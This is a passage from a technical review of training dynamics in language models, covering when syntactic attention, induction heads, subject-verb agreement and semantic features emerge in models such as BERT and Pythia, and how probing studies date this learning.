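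| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% ± 2 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% ± 1 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% ± 3 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% ± 1 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible and BLiMP accuracy ended seven points lower, at 67%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The results support a weaker claim, since 67% is still well above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

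More syntactic attention doesn't improve grammar either. Encouraging it left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse. Across 25 BERT runs that differ only in seed, the UAS does not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. One explanation is that a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more. In the encouraged runs, BLiMP accuracy does start to rise before the UAS levels off.

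The penalty may also have made the models worse at using nearby words in general, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may act on something closely associated with the structure. However, when they shifted the structure onset by lifting the penalty at different times, the capabilities onset still came after it, which supports their interpretation.

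The suppressed models also learned to use context in an unusual order. Their loss dropped suddenly early on, at around step 6,000, when they became better at predicting hidden words from long stretches of text. They improved with shorter contexts later. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a strategy that uses meaning from distant text instead of local syntax and competes with syntactic attention. If they are right, the usual order depends partly on which strategy develops first.

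Lifting the penalty at step 3,000 made the jump in UAS earlier and larger, although the resulting advantage in loss disappeared with longer training. Lifting it during the break, at step 6,000, produced the worst models. When the penalty was kept on longer, the jump never occurred.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden transition in next-token models concerns copying. In the earlier example, a text has mentioned the "Cabinet Office" and reaches "Cabinet" again. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Office". The lower one, a previous-token head, has already recorded in the hidden state at "Office" that the token before it was "Cabinet". At the second "Cabinet", the higher one, called an induction head, gives a large attention weight to any earlier position that follows a "Cabinet", and so raises the score of "Office". An ordinary one-layer model can't do this,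 because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

Researchers detect induction heads by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself, and measuring how much each token in the copy attends to the token that came after its first occurrence. Because the tokens are random, grammar and memorised phrases can't explain this attention pattern.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form abruptly and early in models of every size with more than one layer, during a visible bump in the loss. This period did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings, and small models trained on different data showed the same change. Afterwards, the model was worse at predicting the next token when a repeated word was followed by something different the second time, as expected if it had started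 to copy.

The date of this transition depends on the training set-up. Aoyama and colleagues (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider) trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes $B$, in sequences, and context lengths $C$, in tokens. They found that induction heads start to form after about

$$e^{13.26}\times B^{0.63}\times C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. The formula's predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed dates in models of 50 million to 7 billion weights, and adding model size did not improve it significantly. For Pythia's settings, it gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly step 390.

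The same mechanism can form suddenly or gradually, depending on the training text. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of passages with repeated word pairs, the heads formed more slowly, and with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer they didn't form at all.

A model can be changing internally while its score stays flat before the jump. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held parts of a model fixed during training and identified three components whose interaction produces the sudden change. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often learn a partial solution before the loss drops. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a related case in which attention circuits for recalling facts form while performance is still flat. It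 also cautions that results from small artificial tasks may not carry over to large-scale pretraining.

### Agreement in next-token models

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, came closest to repeating the BERT experiment in next-token models, though their aim was to explain why models' predictions fit human reading times less well after a certain point in training. They measured the UAS and induction heads in Pythia models and small GPT-2 models. In both families, sudden rises in the UAS came before improvements on BLiMP. They then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a version of Chen and colleagues' penalty, which kept the UAS very low and reduced BLiMP accuracy. The link between syntactic attention and grammar therefore also holds in models that see only the preceding words.

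The Pythia results are weaker evidence that the change is sudden, because Aoyama and Wilcox date a transition to the first checkpoint at which a score passes a threshold, and a score that rises slowly will also pass it. They place Pythia's transition at around 2 billion tokens, or step 1,000, where the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. This is later than the formula for induction heads predicts, perhaps because the formula dates the start of the rise. The transition still comes well before most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B emerge, so a model can have heads that copy long before such features appear in a dictionary.

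Yao and colleagues tracked agreement itself in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. On an all-or-nothing test, the ten runs' median accuracy rose from under 2% at step 512 to 96.9% at step 2,000, and was 91.7% at the end of training. The timing was similar in every run, so chance can't explain it, but the learning-rate schedule might contribute. Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, in the middle of the rise, whereas BERT's had ended long before.

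The mechanism kept changing after the score had settled. In Pythia-1B, at first two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's number to the position before the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers lower had become the most important. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

Yao and colleagues measured how many neurons mattered at the subject by finding the smallest group that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with average values had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping in the values from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number had to produce at least half of the switch to the other verb. This group generally shrank over training, though not steadily. In Pythia-1B it had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The mechanism was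 therefore still developing after the jump in accuracy, when the model could first do the task.

A head that attends to subjects may also matter less than its attention pattern suggests. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four such heads in the fully trained small GPT-2. They forced these heads to attend only to "bed" in sentences like "The flower by the bed is". They then compared continuations that suit a flower, such as "blooming", with ones that suit a bed, such as "made". The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject.

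On this measure, the effect was not reliably larger than the effect of doing the same to four random heads. It was larger on a second measure that used all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information also reaches the verb by other routes, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. The second explanation is plausible because the leading head changed during training in Pythia, but Timkey and Linzen could not test it because GPT-2's training checkpoints are not public.

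### Transitions hidden in a smooth loss

A model can learn suddenly even when its loss curve is smooth. If it learned 20 constructions abruptly, each at a different step and each worth 0.01 of loss, the total loss would fall by 0.2 in small steps that look like a gradual decline. A model can even get worse at one task while its total loss keeps falling. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that Pythia-160M's accuracy on one test falls below chance and then recovers, while its loss on ordinary text falls at every checkpoint measured from step 1,000 to step 10,000.

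Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for sudden changes without choosing an ability in advance. Their method, POLCA, separates the loss by token and by direction of movement in the space of the model's weights:

1. At regular checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. Discard any direction along which the average loss rises over training.
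2. For every token $x$ in a test sample and every direction $b$, estimate how much the movement of the weights $\theta$ along $b$ changed the loss on that token. The main term is $\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$, and a second term corrects for curvature. If the slope along $b$ is −0.2 and the weights move by 0.5, the contribution is −0.1.
3. Add up these contributions over training, which gives one curve per token and direction.
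4. For each direction, drop the tokens whose curve rises overall, and group the rest by the shape and timing of their curves. Tokens whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction may depend on the same skill.

They first tried POLCA on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, a task with known skills such as carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the best group for carrying contained 51% carries, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. About 36% of the POLCA groups changed most sharply after the overall loss had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

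They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Ann, the guard". For some of these groups, the loss dropped suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss changed smoothly.

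This supports the idea that a model learns parts of syntax at many separate moments, but it is limited evidence about order. The automatic labels were based on parts of speech, so they were biased toward grammatical descriptions over semantic ones. A sudden drop in loss along one direction also doesn't mean the model suddenly predicts those tokens better, because movement along other directions can smooth out the total loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to large models, since it needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

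### How much of syntax belongs to one drop

Ge and colleagues asked whether individual features form abruptly enough to make up sudden transitions. They measured the time from each feature's first appearance to its peak and found that some features form quickly and others slowly. By this measure, a fast feature can look slow if it makes a trivial gain late in training, and a slow one can look abrupt if it forms late, when checkpoints are far apart. Xu and colleagues found that features mostly form gradually.

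Accuracy can rise suddenly even when features develop gradually, as in the earlier example of the two verbs. The probe results for Pythia-6.9B follow this pattern. Probes could read the subject's number by step 512, and the model's output became accurate only afterwards.

One steep drop in BERT's loss can reasonably be linked to the arrival of much of the grammar that BLiMP tests. The evidence for such a link is weaker in next-token models. In Pythia, agreement across a short phrase appears between steps 512 and 2,000, but during the same period induction heads become strong, most features turn sharply, the readout reorganises and warmup ends. Any of these changes could explain a fall in the loss over this period.

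Models also learn much of syntax outside this period, if at all. Pythia-1B's output is still near chance on agreement across a relative clause at step 2,000, and some models never master certain BLiMP constructions. In these models, one early transition can account for at most simple agreement and perhaps other constructions of similar difficulty. Suppressing syntactic attention and copying separately could show how much each contributes to the fall in loss. Aoyama and Wilcox did this, but only in two-layer models, because they lacked the computing resources for larger ones.

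## Semantic features, and whether they come after syntax

In Pythia models, simple subject-verb agreement appears in the output by about step 2,000. Whether semantic features come later depends on what "semantic" means. By step 1,000, the readout of Pythia-160M already separates broad categories of word meaning, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-12B, scores on a test of world knowledge are still rising after scores on grammar tests have levelled off.

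### Five kinds of meaning

The four kinds of meaning described earlier become five here, because researchers test word meaning in two ways, by similarity and by category.

| Kind of meaning | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Word similarity | Is "car" closer in meaning to "truck" than to "road"? |
| Word category | Does "dog" belong with the nouns for animals? |
| Roles in a sentence | In "The dog took a long walk in the park", who took a walk? |
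| Subject matter | Is a passage about chemistry or about law? |
| Knowledge of the world | Which word completes "You can use … to bathe your dog"? |

Word similarity and word category concern single words, so a model can store them in each word's vector without moving information between positions. Identifying roles requires syntax, because "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same words, and only their order shows who bit whom. Identifying subject matter requires less structure, since a passage that mentions acids and solvents is probably about chemistry whatever order the words come in. Knowledge of the world often consists of single facts, and a model can learn a fact only after reading text that states or implies it.

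### Word similarity

The evidence for early word meaning comes partly from the embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the model. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, followed them through 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They used representational similarity analysis, which needs no probe. It measures how far two sources agree about which words are close together:

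1. Calculate the distance between the embeddings of each pair of words.
2. Take a second set of distances for the same pairs, from human ratings or from a grammatical classification.
3. Correlate the two sets, and repeat this at every checkpoint.

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which compares the pairs two at a time and counts how often both sources agree about which pair is closer:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreements}-\text{disagreements}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

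Suppose people rate "truck" as most similar to "car", then "road", then "Tuesday". If their embedding distances from "car" are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, all three pairwise comparisons agree with the ratings and τ is 1. If the distances for "road" and "Tuesday" are swapped, one comparison disagrees and τ is 0.33.

For meaning, the researchers used two collections of human ratings of word pairs. The larger, SimLex-999, covers 999 pairs. For syntax, they set the distance between two words to 0 if they share a part of speech and 1 otherwise. They did the same with grammatical and usage tags from Wiktionary, such as "transitive", and with VerbNet classes, which group verbs that occur in the same sentence patterns.

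In Pythia-12B, the correlation with SimLex reaches roughly its final level within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. The correlations with the three syntactic classifications peak at around 15% of training, near step 21,000, then settle at a lower level. OLMo-7B gives very similar results, except that its correlation with part of speech keeps rising after a sharp bend at about the same point.

These dates show that the model learns word similarity before the grammatical organisation of its vocabulary is complete. They don't show that word meaning emerges before part of speech, because the date for word similarity marks a plateau while the date for part of speech marks a peak, and the part-of-speech curve was rising before then. Part of speech is unlikely to explain the SimLex result, since both words in a SimLex pair always have the same part of speech.

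The later fall in the syntactic correlations does not necessarily mean that the embeddings lose grammatical information, because other distinctions may come to account for more of the distances between them. For example, words with similar frequency ranks move closer together throughout training. When the researchers combined part of speech with the Wiktionary tags, the correlation was higher than for either alone and rose more steadily.

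The early date applies mainly to common words, because the comparison includes only words that are single tokens in the models' vocabulary. Rarer words keep moving. After step 20,000, the pairs that draw closest together are nearly all technical nouns and their plurals, such as "photon" and "photons". Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that this is a side effect of learning the words' meanings, since the two forms mean almost the same thing. They acknowledge that their method can't fully separate the effects of frequency from those of grammar and meaning.

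The embeddings also capture similarity in meaning better than relatedness. At the end of training, Pythia's correlation is 0.56 with ratings of similarity ("car" and "truck") but only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness ("car" and "road"). For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the figures are 0.59 and 0.50. Similar words can often replace each other in a sentence, so representing similarity helps a model predict the next word. The model may represent relatedness in higher layers, where it can use the context.

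### Word categories

Word categories appear in the readout at a similar point in training. If all nouns for animals share a direction in the readout, a hidden state that points in that direction raises all their scores, which helps predict the next word after "The vet examined the". To find when these categories form, He and colleagues took 35 broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary database organised by meaning. For each category, they trained a probe on two-thirds of the readout's rows to tell words in the category from all others, and tested it on the rest. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of category words it accepts and the share of other words it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

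In Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy rises from 49.9% at step 0 to 87.4% at the end of training. All 35 categories meet the researchers' criterion for readability by step 1,000, and 33 make their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the categories become readable between steps 128 and 2,000, with a median of step 512.

A probe could succeed without information about meaning if, say, words for animals were shorter or rarer than other words. To rule this out, He and colleagues compared the results with probes given only properties such as a token's length and frequency, probes for random sets of words that matched the category in these properties, and probes trained on shuffled labels. By step 1,000, each of the 35 categories scores higher than 95% of the random sets and 95% of the shuffled versions. When variants such as "dog" and "Dog" are never split between the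 training and test data, 34 categories are readable by step 1,000 and the final median falls to 84.1%.

However, the controls do not seem to match words for part of speech. If half of the non-animal words are nouns, a probe that had learned only to recognise nouns would correctly classify every animal word and half of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Some of the early rise may therefore come from part of speech, though the final median is too high for that to be the only cause.

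Even so, these categories are among the earliest abstract distinctions whose emergence has been dated. A probe can detect whether a subject is singular or plural from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states by training step 512, so word categories and simple grammar become detectable at about the same time.

### Subject-matter concepts

Features for subject matter seem to appear later, but estimates of when they appear are much less reliable. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for features that correspond to academic subjects in Pythia-12B. They ran about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions through the final checkpoint, kept the hidden state of each question's last token, and fitted a sparse autoencoder with 512 entries, only one of which could be active per question. A language model labelled each entry based on ten questions that activated it. The researchers kept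 only the entries whose labels could be used to separate five active questions from five inactive ones with at most one false positive. They then ran the questions through 24 earlier checkpoints and recorded which of the remaining entries became active.

Before step 1,000, fewer than 3% were active. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, jumped by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99%. Entries for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps of training, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

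These dates are later than those for simple agreement, as the proposed order predicts. But the dictionary comes from the final checkpoint alone, so it can detect a concept at an earlier checkpoint only if the concept already has its final direction. Ge and colleagues found that most features in two other Pythia models turn sharply around step 1,000 and keep rotating afterwards, so a concept could be present at step 5,000 in a direction that the dictionary doesn't contain. Such rotation would also explain the fall after step 20,000 better than a brief loss of a third of the model's concepts. Sawmya and colleagues mention a reorganisation of features as one possible cause of the fall.

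Their comparison of layers shows how easily a fixed dictionary can miss information. Entries fitted to the lowest layers are active there, barely active in the middle of the network, and partly active again at the last layer. The middle layers presumably still hold the information in another form, since the model can recover it later. An inactive entry at an early checkpoint is equally weak evidence that a concept is missing.

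The differences between subjects are also doubtful. An entry that is active in a nearly untrained network can't reflect knowledge of physics. It may instead respond to the last token of the question, which an untrained network can already identify. In physics and mathematics, that token will often be a number. The date for history is based on three entries, labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", none of which is specifically about history.

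Among fully trained Pythia models, fewer than 5% of the concepts are active in those with under 200 million weights, and about 95% are active in the one with 410 million. To apply one dictionary to every size, Sawmya and colleagues rotated each smaller model's hidden states to match those of Pythia-12B as closely as possible. One of their two measures of how well the rotation preserves the relations between hidden states is low for the smallest models and also rises sharply at 410 million weights. The jump in active concepts may therefore reflect a better match to Pythia-12B rather than a minimum size for storing concepts.

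### The argument that syntax comes first

The claim that models learn syntax before semantics rests largely on comparisons between probes. The argument has three premises:

1. Probes for syntax level off earlier in training than probes for meaning.
2. A probe levels off when the model has finished learning the property.
3. The syntactic and semantic tasks are otherwise comparable, so that a difference in timing comes from the difference between syntax and meaning.

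The direct evidence for the first premise comes from five studies published between 2018 and 2023, none of which tracked the training of a next-token transformer like Pythia. Their syntactic tasks include part of speech, constituents (labelling a group of words as, say, a noun phrase) and dependencies (finding the word that each word modifies). Their semantic tasks include roles, topic, named entities (labelling names as people, places or organisations) and coreference (deciding whether "the guard" and "she" are the same person).

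In the earliest study, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a two-layer LSTM language model for 50 passes over 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. They also trained separate networks to predict the next word's tag instead of the word itself, and measured how strongly the language model's hidden states correlated with those of each tagger. The tags were parts of speech, semantic tags (which distinguish, for example, the different functions of a comma) and topics (which of 100 Wikipedia articles the word came from).

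The other four used masked models related to BERT. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, probed ALBERT, a version of BERT whose layers share their weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, tested about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, another version of BERT, across a million training steps. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa for hundreds of passes over only about 103 million tokens. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, tested BERT models from five seeds on nine tasks, at 58 checkpoints per seed across two million steps.

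| Study | Syntactic tasks | Semantic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Saphra and Lopez | Part of speech has the strongest correlation | Semantic tags are lower; topic is lowest and slowest to settle |
| Chiang and colleagues | Part of speech and constituents stop improving by step 100,000 | Roles peak near step 150,000, then decline slightly |
| Liu and colleagues | 97% of the improvement comes in the first 20% of training | Most tests of facts and common sense need over half of training to reach 97% of their best score |
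| Nikoulina and colleagues | Part of speech, constituents and dependencies are best after 30 to 60 passes | Named entities and roles keep improving |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | Part of speech converges by step 10,000, dependencies at about 100,000 | Topic converges by step 10,000, coreference at about 100,000; named entities improve after that |

Part of speech is among the first tasks to level off in every study, so the first premise holds for that task but is less certain for syntax in general. In the BERT models of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, topic converges well before dependencies. Chiang and colleagues conclude that syntactic and semantic knowledge develop simultaneously, because all four of their tasks improve together early in ALBERT's training. They found the same with BERT and ELECTRA, a related model.

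### Does levelling off date learning?

A task that is easy for a probe has little room to improve, so its curve goes flat early whether or not the model is still learning. To look past this ceiling, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the hidden states but not the labels:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{x,y}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma)$$

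The left-hand term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels $y$, which is low if the probe $\theta$ gives them high probabilities $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ from the hidden states $x$. The right-hand term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, given by the KL divergence between $\beta$, the distribution of probe weights after fitting, and $\gamma$, a starting distribution that favours simple probes. Accuracy is the same whether a label has a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, provided it is the top choice, but encoding the label takes 0.74 bits in the first case and 0.014 in the second.

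By this measure, the BERT models are still learning about part of speech after step 10,000, although the probe's score has converged by then. The directions the probes use also keep changing until the end of training for every task. An early plateau therefore shows when a simple probe can do the task well, but the model's representation of the property can keep improving long after that.

The definition of convergence matters as well. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count a task as converged when it reaches 90% of its final score, which favours tasks that start high. Suppose one task rises from 60% to 90% and another from 10% to 60%. The first converges at 81%, after 70% of its total gain, and the second at 54%, after 88% of its gain. If both progress at the same relative pace, the first will converge sooner. Part of speech also starts high, since probes already score above 60% on it in the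 untrained BERT model.

In the same BERT models, scores for most tasks, both syntactic and semantic, rise steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The tasks differ mainly in how long they keep improving after that. Saphra and Lopez's measurements don't cover the initial rise, because their first checkpoint comes after a full pass through the data, or more than 150,000 updates.

### Are the tasks comparable?

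The syntactic and semantic tasks also differ in other important ways, such as whether the words involved form a small closed set or an open one. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues broke their scores down by class, they found that most parts of speech stop improving by step 10,000, but nouns do not. Among named entities, times and numbers level off early, while people and organisations continue to improve. Grammatical relations marked by function words settle early, and relations between clauses settle only towards step 100,000. In each task, the slow classes involve an open-ended vocabulary or words that are far apart, so these properties may explain the timing better than the division between syntax and semantics.

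The results for topic are the clearest sign that task and method matter. Topic is the slowest property to emerge in the LSTM and one of the fastest in BERT. The LSTM trained on stretches of only 35 tokens, while BERT reads much longer passages. Saphra and Lopez also tested for the topic of the next word, whereas the BERT probes test for the topic of a word the model has already seen, which the word itself may reveal. The semantic tagger in the LSTM study learned from a different corpus than the language model, which could have lowered its correlation. The part-of-speech tagger with the strongest correlation learned from the same Wikipedia text as the language model, and it no longer had a consistent lead when the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one.

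Researchers disagree about which tasks are semantic, so the same task can be used as evidence for both late semantics and early linguistic knowledge. Nikoulina and colleagues count named entities as semantic and find that performance on them keeps improving after syntax has levelled off. Liu and colleagues include them in a set of linguistic tasks that all level off early.

Tests of facts are also harder to pass because of their format, which is unrelated to meaning. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the model has to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary, such as "symbols" in a sentence about what a Turing machine handles on a tape. In the probing tasks, a trained classifier chooses among a limited number of labels. In the terms used earlier, the syntactic information only has to be available, while the fact has to be natively expressed.

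This difference can't explain the whole delay. Liu and colleagues also tested common sense by checking whether the model gives a higher score to "Money can be used for buying cars" than to the same sentence with "stars". BLiMP tests grammar in the same format, and RoBERTa generally learns it much faster. Their conclusion that world knowledge comes later than grammar is therefore better supported than the general claim about semantics. World knowledge is also less stable. In ALBERT, the scores for some types of fact rise and fall until the end of training, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that the model forgets facts that haven't appeared recently in its training data.

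### Semantic tasks that presuppose syntax

Some tests of meaning require syntax, which partly explains the order in which models learn to pass them. To answer "Who took a walk?", a model must find the subject of "took", so it can't do well on semantic roles without some syntax. If models learn roles after subjects, that is therefore only weak evidence of a general tendency to learn syntax first. Word similarity doesn't depend on syntax in this way, and it is also the kind of meaning with the strongest evidence of being learned early.

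Saphra and Lopez warn that an early plateau for syntax does not show that the model builds meaning on top of it. They point out that simple, frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones, so part of speech might be delaying semantic features instead of supporting them. To test this, they suggest making a language model's hidden states uncorrelated with particular aspects of linguistic structure. The ALBERT results at least show that the model starts learning semantic roles before it finishes learning syntax, because the probe for roles improves during the same period as the probe for constituents.

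### Probes that learn the task themselves

Part of a probe's score comes from the probe's own training, and this part differs between tasks. The untrained BERT models score above 60% on both coreference and part of speech, probably because the probes memorise which label goes with which word. Saphra and Lopez found that the scores of ordinary probes on their LSTM barely changed throughout the model's training, although its loss and hidden states changed a great deal.

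In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) show how large this contribution can be in next-token models. They trained four small transformers on the same 103 million tokens of Wikipedia that Nikoulina and colleagues used. They then froze the layers and trained a linear classifier to mark the answers to questions about roles, while letting the tokens' input vectors adapt. For comparison, they did the same with untrained layers and also retrained whole pretrained models on the task. Scores measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer, and model sizes exclude the embeddings.

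| Weights | Untrained layers | Pretrained layers, frozen | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| 3.2 million | 25.3% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| 18.9 million | 25.5% | 43.6% | 63.8% |
| 56.7 million | 26.1% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

Pretraining adds 12 to 19 percentage points, so the models learn something about roles from predicting the next word. But even for the largest model, untrained layers score more than half as high as frozen pretrained ones. Someone who saw only the 44.7% score would greatly overestimate what pretraining taught the model. When the researchers left the input vectors unchanged and fitted probes to single layers, the scores were between 10% and 26%, although these probes had only 500 training examples.

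Nikoulina and colleagues defend the use of probes for comparing checkpoints. If every checkpoint has hidden states of the same size and the probes are equally powerful, any difference in score should come from the hidden states. This is a good argument for following one task through training, but not for comparing tasks, because the share of the score that the probe can learn by itself may be large for part of speech and small for semantic roles. Comparing each score with its value at step 0 partly corrects for this, but the tasks still differ in difficulty and in the highest score a probe can reach.

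### Evidence from next-token models

Griffiths and Musolesi tested their models only after pretraining, so their results don't show when roles emerge. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* offers a closer comparison, because it follows grammar and several kinds of meaning through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. It finds that the model learns the form of phrases like "let alone" well before their meaning, but this result depends on a carefully controlled test. After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", the model should assign a higher probability to text saying that lifting the tiny rock is easier than to text saying it is harder. However, it might do this only because it has learned about rocks, not because it has learned what "let alone" means.

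The researchers repeat the test with "or" in place of "let alone" to remove the influence of world knowledge. In each case, they measure how strongly the model favours "easier" over "harder", as a difference in log-probability, and count an item as correct if the difference is larger with "let alone". If the differences were 3.0 with "let alone" and 2.5 with "or", the phrase would have added 0.5. They also reverse the sentence to "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies something false about rocks. Pythia-12B's accuracy changes similarly over training on both versions, though it ends lower on the false one, so the model learns what the phrase means rather than relying only on plausibility.

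In this model, one kind of semantic knowledge develops on a similar schedule to grammar, while two others take longer. Across the same checkpoints, accuracy on COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things nouns refer to, levels off relatively early, like accuracy on the grammar test BLiMP and well before the model learns what the phrases mean. Accuracy on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, rises more gradually.

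From one checkpoint to the next, gains in the meaning of the phrases also tend to coincide with gains in EWoK's physical relations category (correlation 0.48), but they have almost no correlation with gains on BLiMP. The link to physical relations is tentative because there are only 18 such changes and it was one of several areas of world knowledge that could have shown a correlation.

Features that a model uses for agreement show a similar trend. In one comparison by Bayazit and colleagues, a feature for multi-word names has 77% of its total effect at the last of three checkpoints. This measures when the feature matters for choosing a verb, but the model may have represented such names much earlier.

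The comparison between form and meaning in Pythia-12B has a similar limit. The tests of form check whether the model knows where a phrase like "let alone" can appear, while the tests of meaning require it to draw a conclusion about a scale such as size or weight. In an earlier test that used arbitrary pairs, such as an orange crate and a green crate, a small model showed no understanding of what "let alone" means. The newer test uses pairs with a natural scale, and several models of modest size show that understanding. Its designers expect that better tests might also show it emerging earlier in training.

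## From single tokens to general categories, or the reverse

The proposed order, from tokens to syntax to meaning, also seems to run from the particular to the general. Several studies using sparse dictionaries support this, finding features for single tokens early in training and features for broad concepts later. A study of verbs in GPT-2 reports the opposite. The model's predictions distinguish classes of verbs before they distinguish the verbs within a class.

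### What makes a feature abstract

A feature is more abstract when it responds in the same way to a wider range of tokens and contexts. A feature that is active only at "keys" is much less abstract than one that is active at every plural noun.

Syntactic and semantic features can be narrow or broad. A syntactic feature might be active only at the English word "that" when it opens a relative clause, or at relative pronouns in five languages. A semantic feature might cover only words for a boss, or anything related to authority.

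Abstraction also differs from complexity, which is how much computation a feature requires. A previous-token feature that is active whenever the preceding token is "the" covers thousands of different tokens, but the model can compute it from that preceding token alone. By contrast, a feature that is active at "cabinet" only when the subject of the clause is plural covers a single token, but the model has to find the subject to compute it.

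A feature's range of tokens and its range of contexts can also change separately. Xu and colleagues describe a feature for the word "firm" that is active in both "hold firm" and "law firm" at step 0, but only in the business sense by the end of training. The token stayed the same while the range of contexts narrowed, so by this definition the feature became less abstract as it came to track meaning.

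### Labelled features at six checkpoints

Inaba and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary to each of six checkpoints of their Japanese-English model and labelled the first 100 features of each by hand. Token-level features become more common from early to middle training, and concept-level features from middle to late training. The share of features that no one could interpret falls steadily.

In the published examples from step 100, one feature is active on pieces of "Earl of Scarbrough", on "pollution" and on the Japanese for "Japan's", which have no apparent connection. At step 10,000, features detect the word "known", the letters "erial" in "aerial", or the Japanese word for equipment. At the end of training, one feature is active where a text defines a term and another where it describes the smell or colour of a substance, and both respond to English and Japanese. The change is in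 the proportions of specific and general features, since the final dictionary still has a feature for "mile" and the step 10,000 dictionary already has a feature for biographical background.

These proportions are rough. With 100 features, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the labels depend on one group's judgement. For example, the researchers class a feature for proper nouns as concept-level because its tokens supposedly mean the same thing, though proper nouns share little besides their grammatical category. The texts were the first 64 tokens of Wikipedia articles, which often define a term or introduce a person, so the dictionaries probably contain more features for definitions and biographies than other texts would have produced.

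The researchers also sorted all 32,768 features at each checkpoint by language, which needed no human labels. A feature counts as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text that activates it is in that language, and otherwise as mixed. Mixed features are common early in training, rarer by the middle as single-language features increase, and then more common again. The early mixed features are mostly the uninterpretable ones, whereas the late ones include features that respond to the same concept in both languages. The automatic count doesn't distinguish between these, and it would count a feature for digits as mixed too. The conclusion that the model learns each language first and connects them later therefore still rests partly on reading examples.

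### SAE-Track and the progress measure

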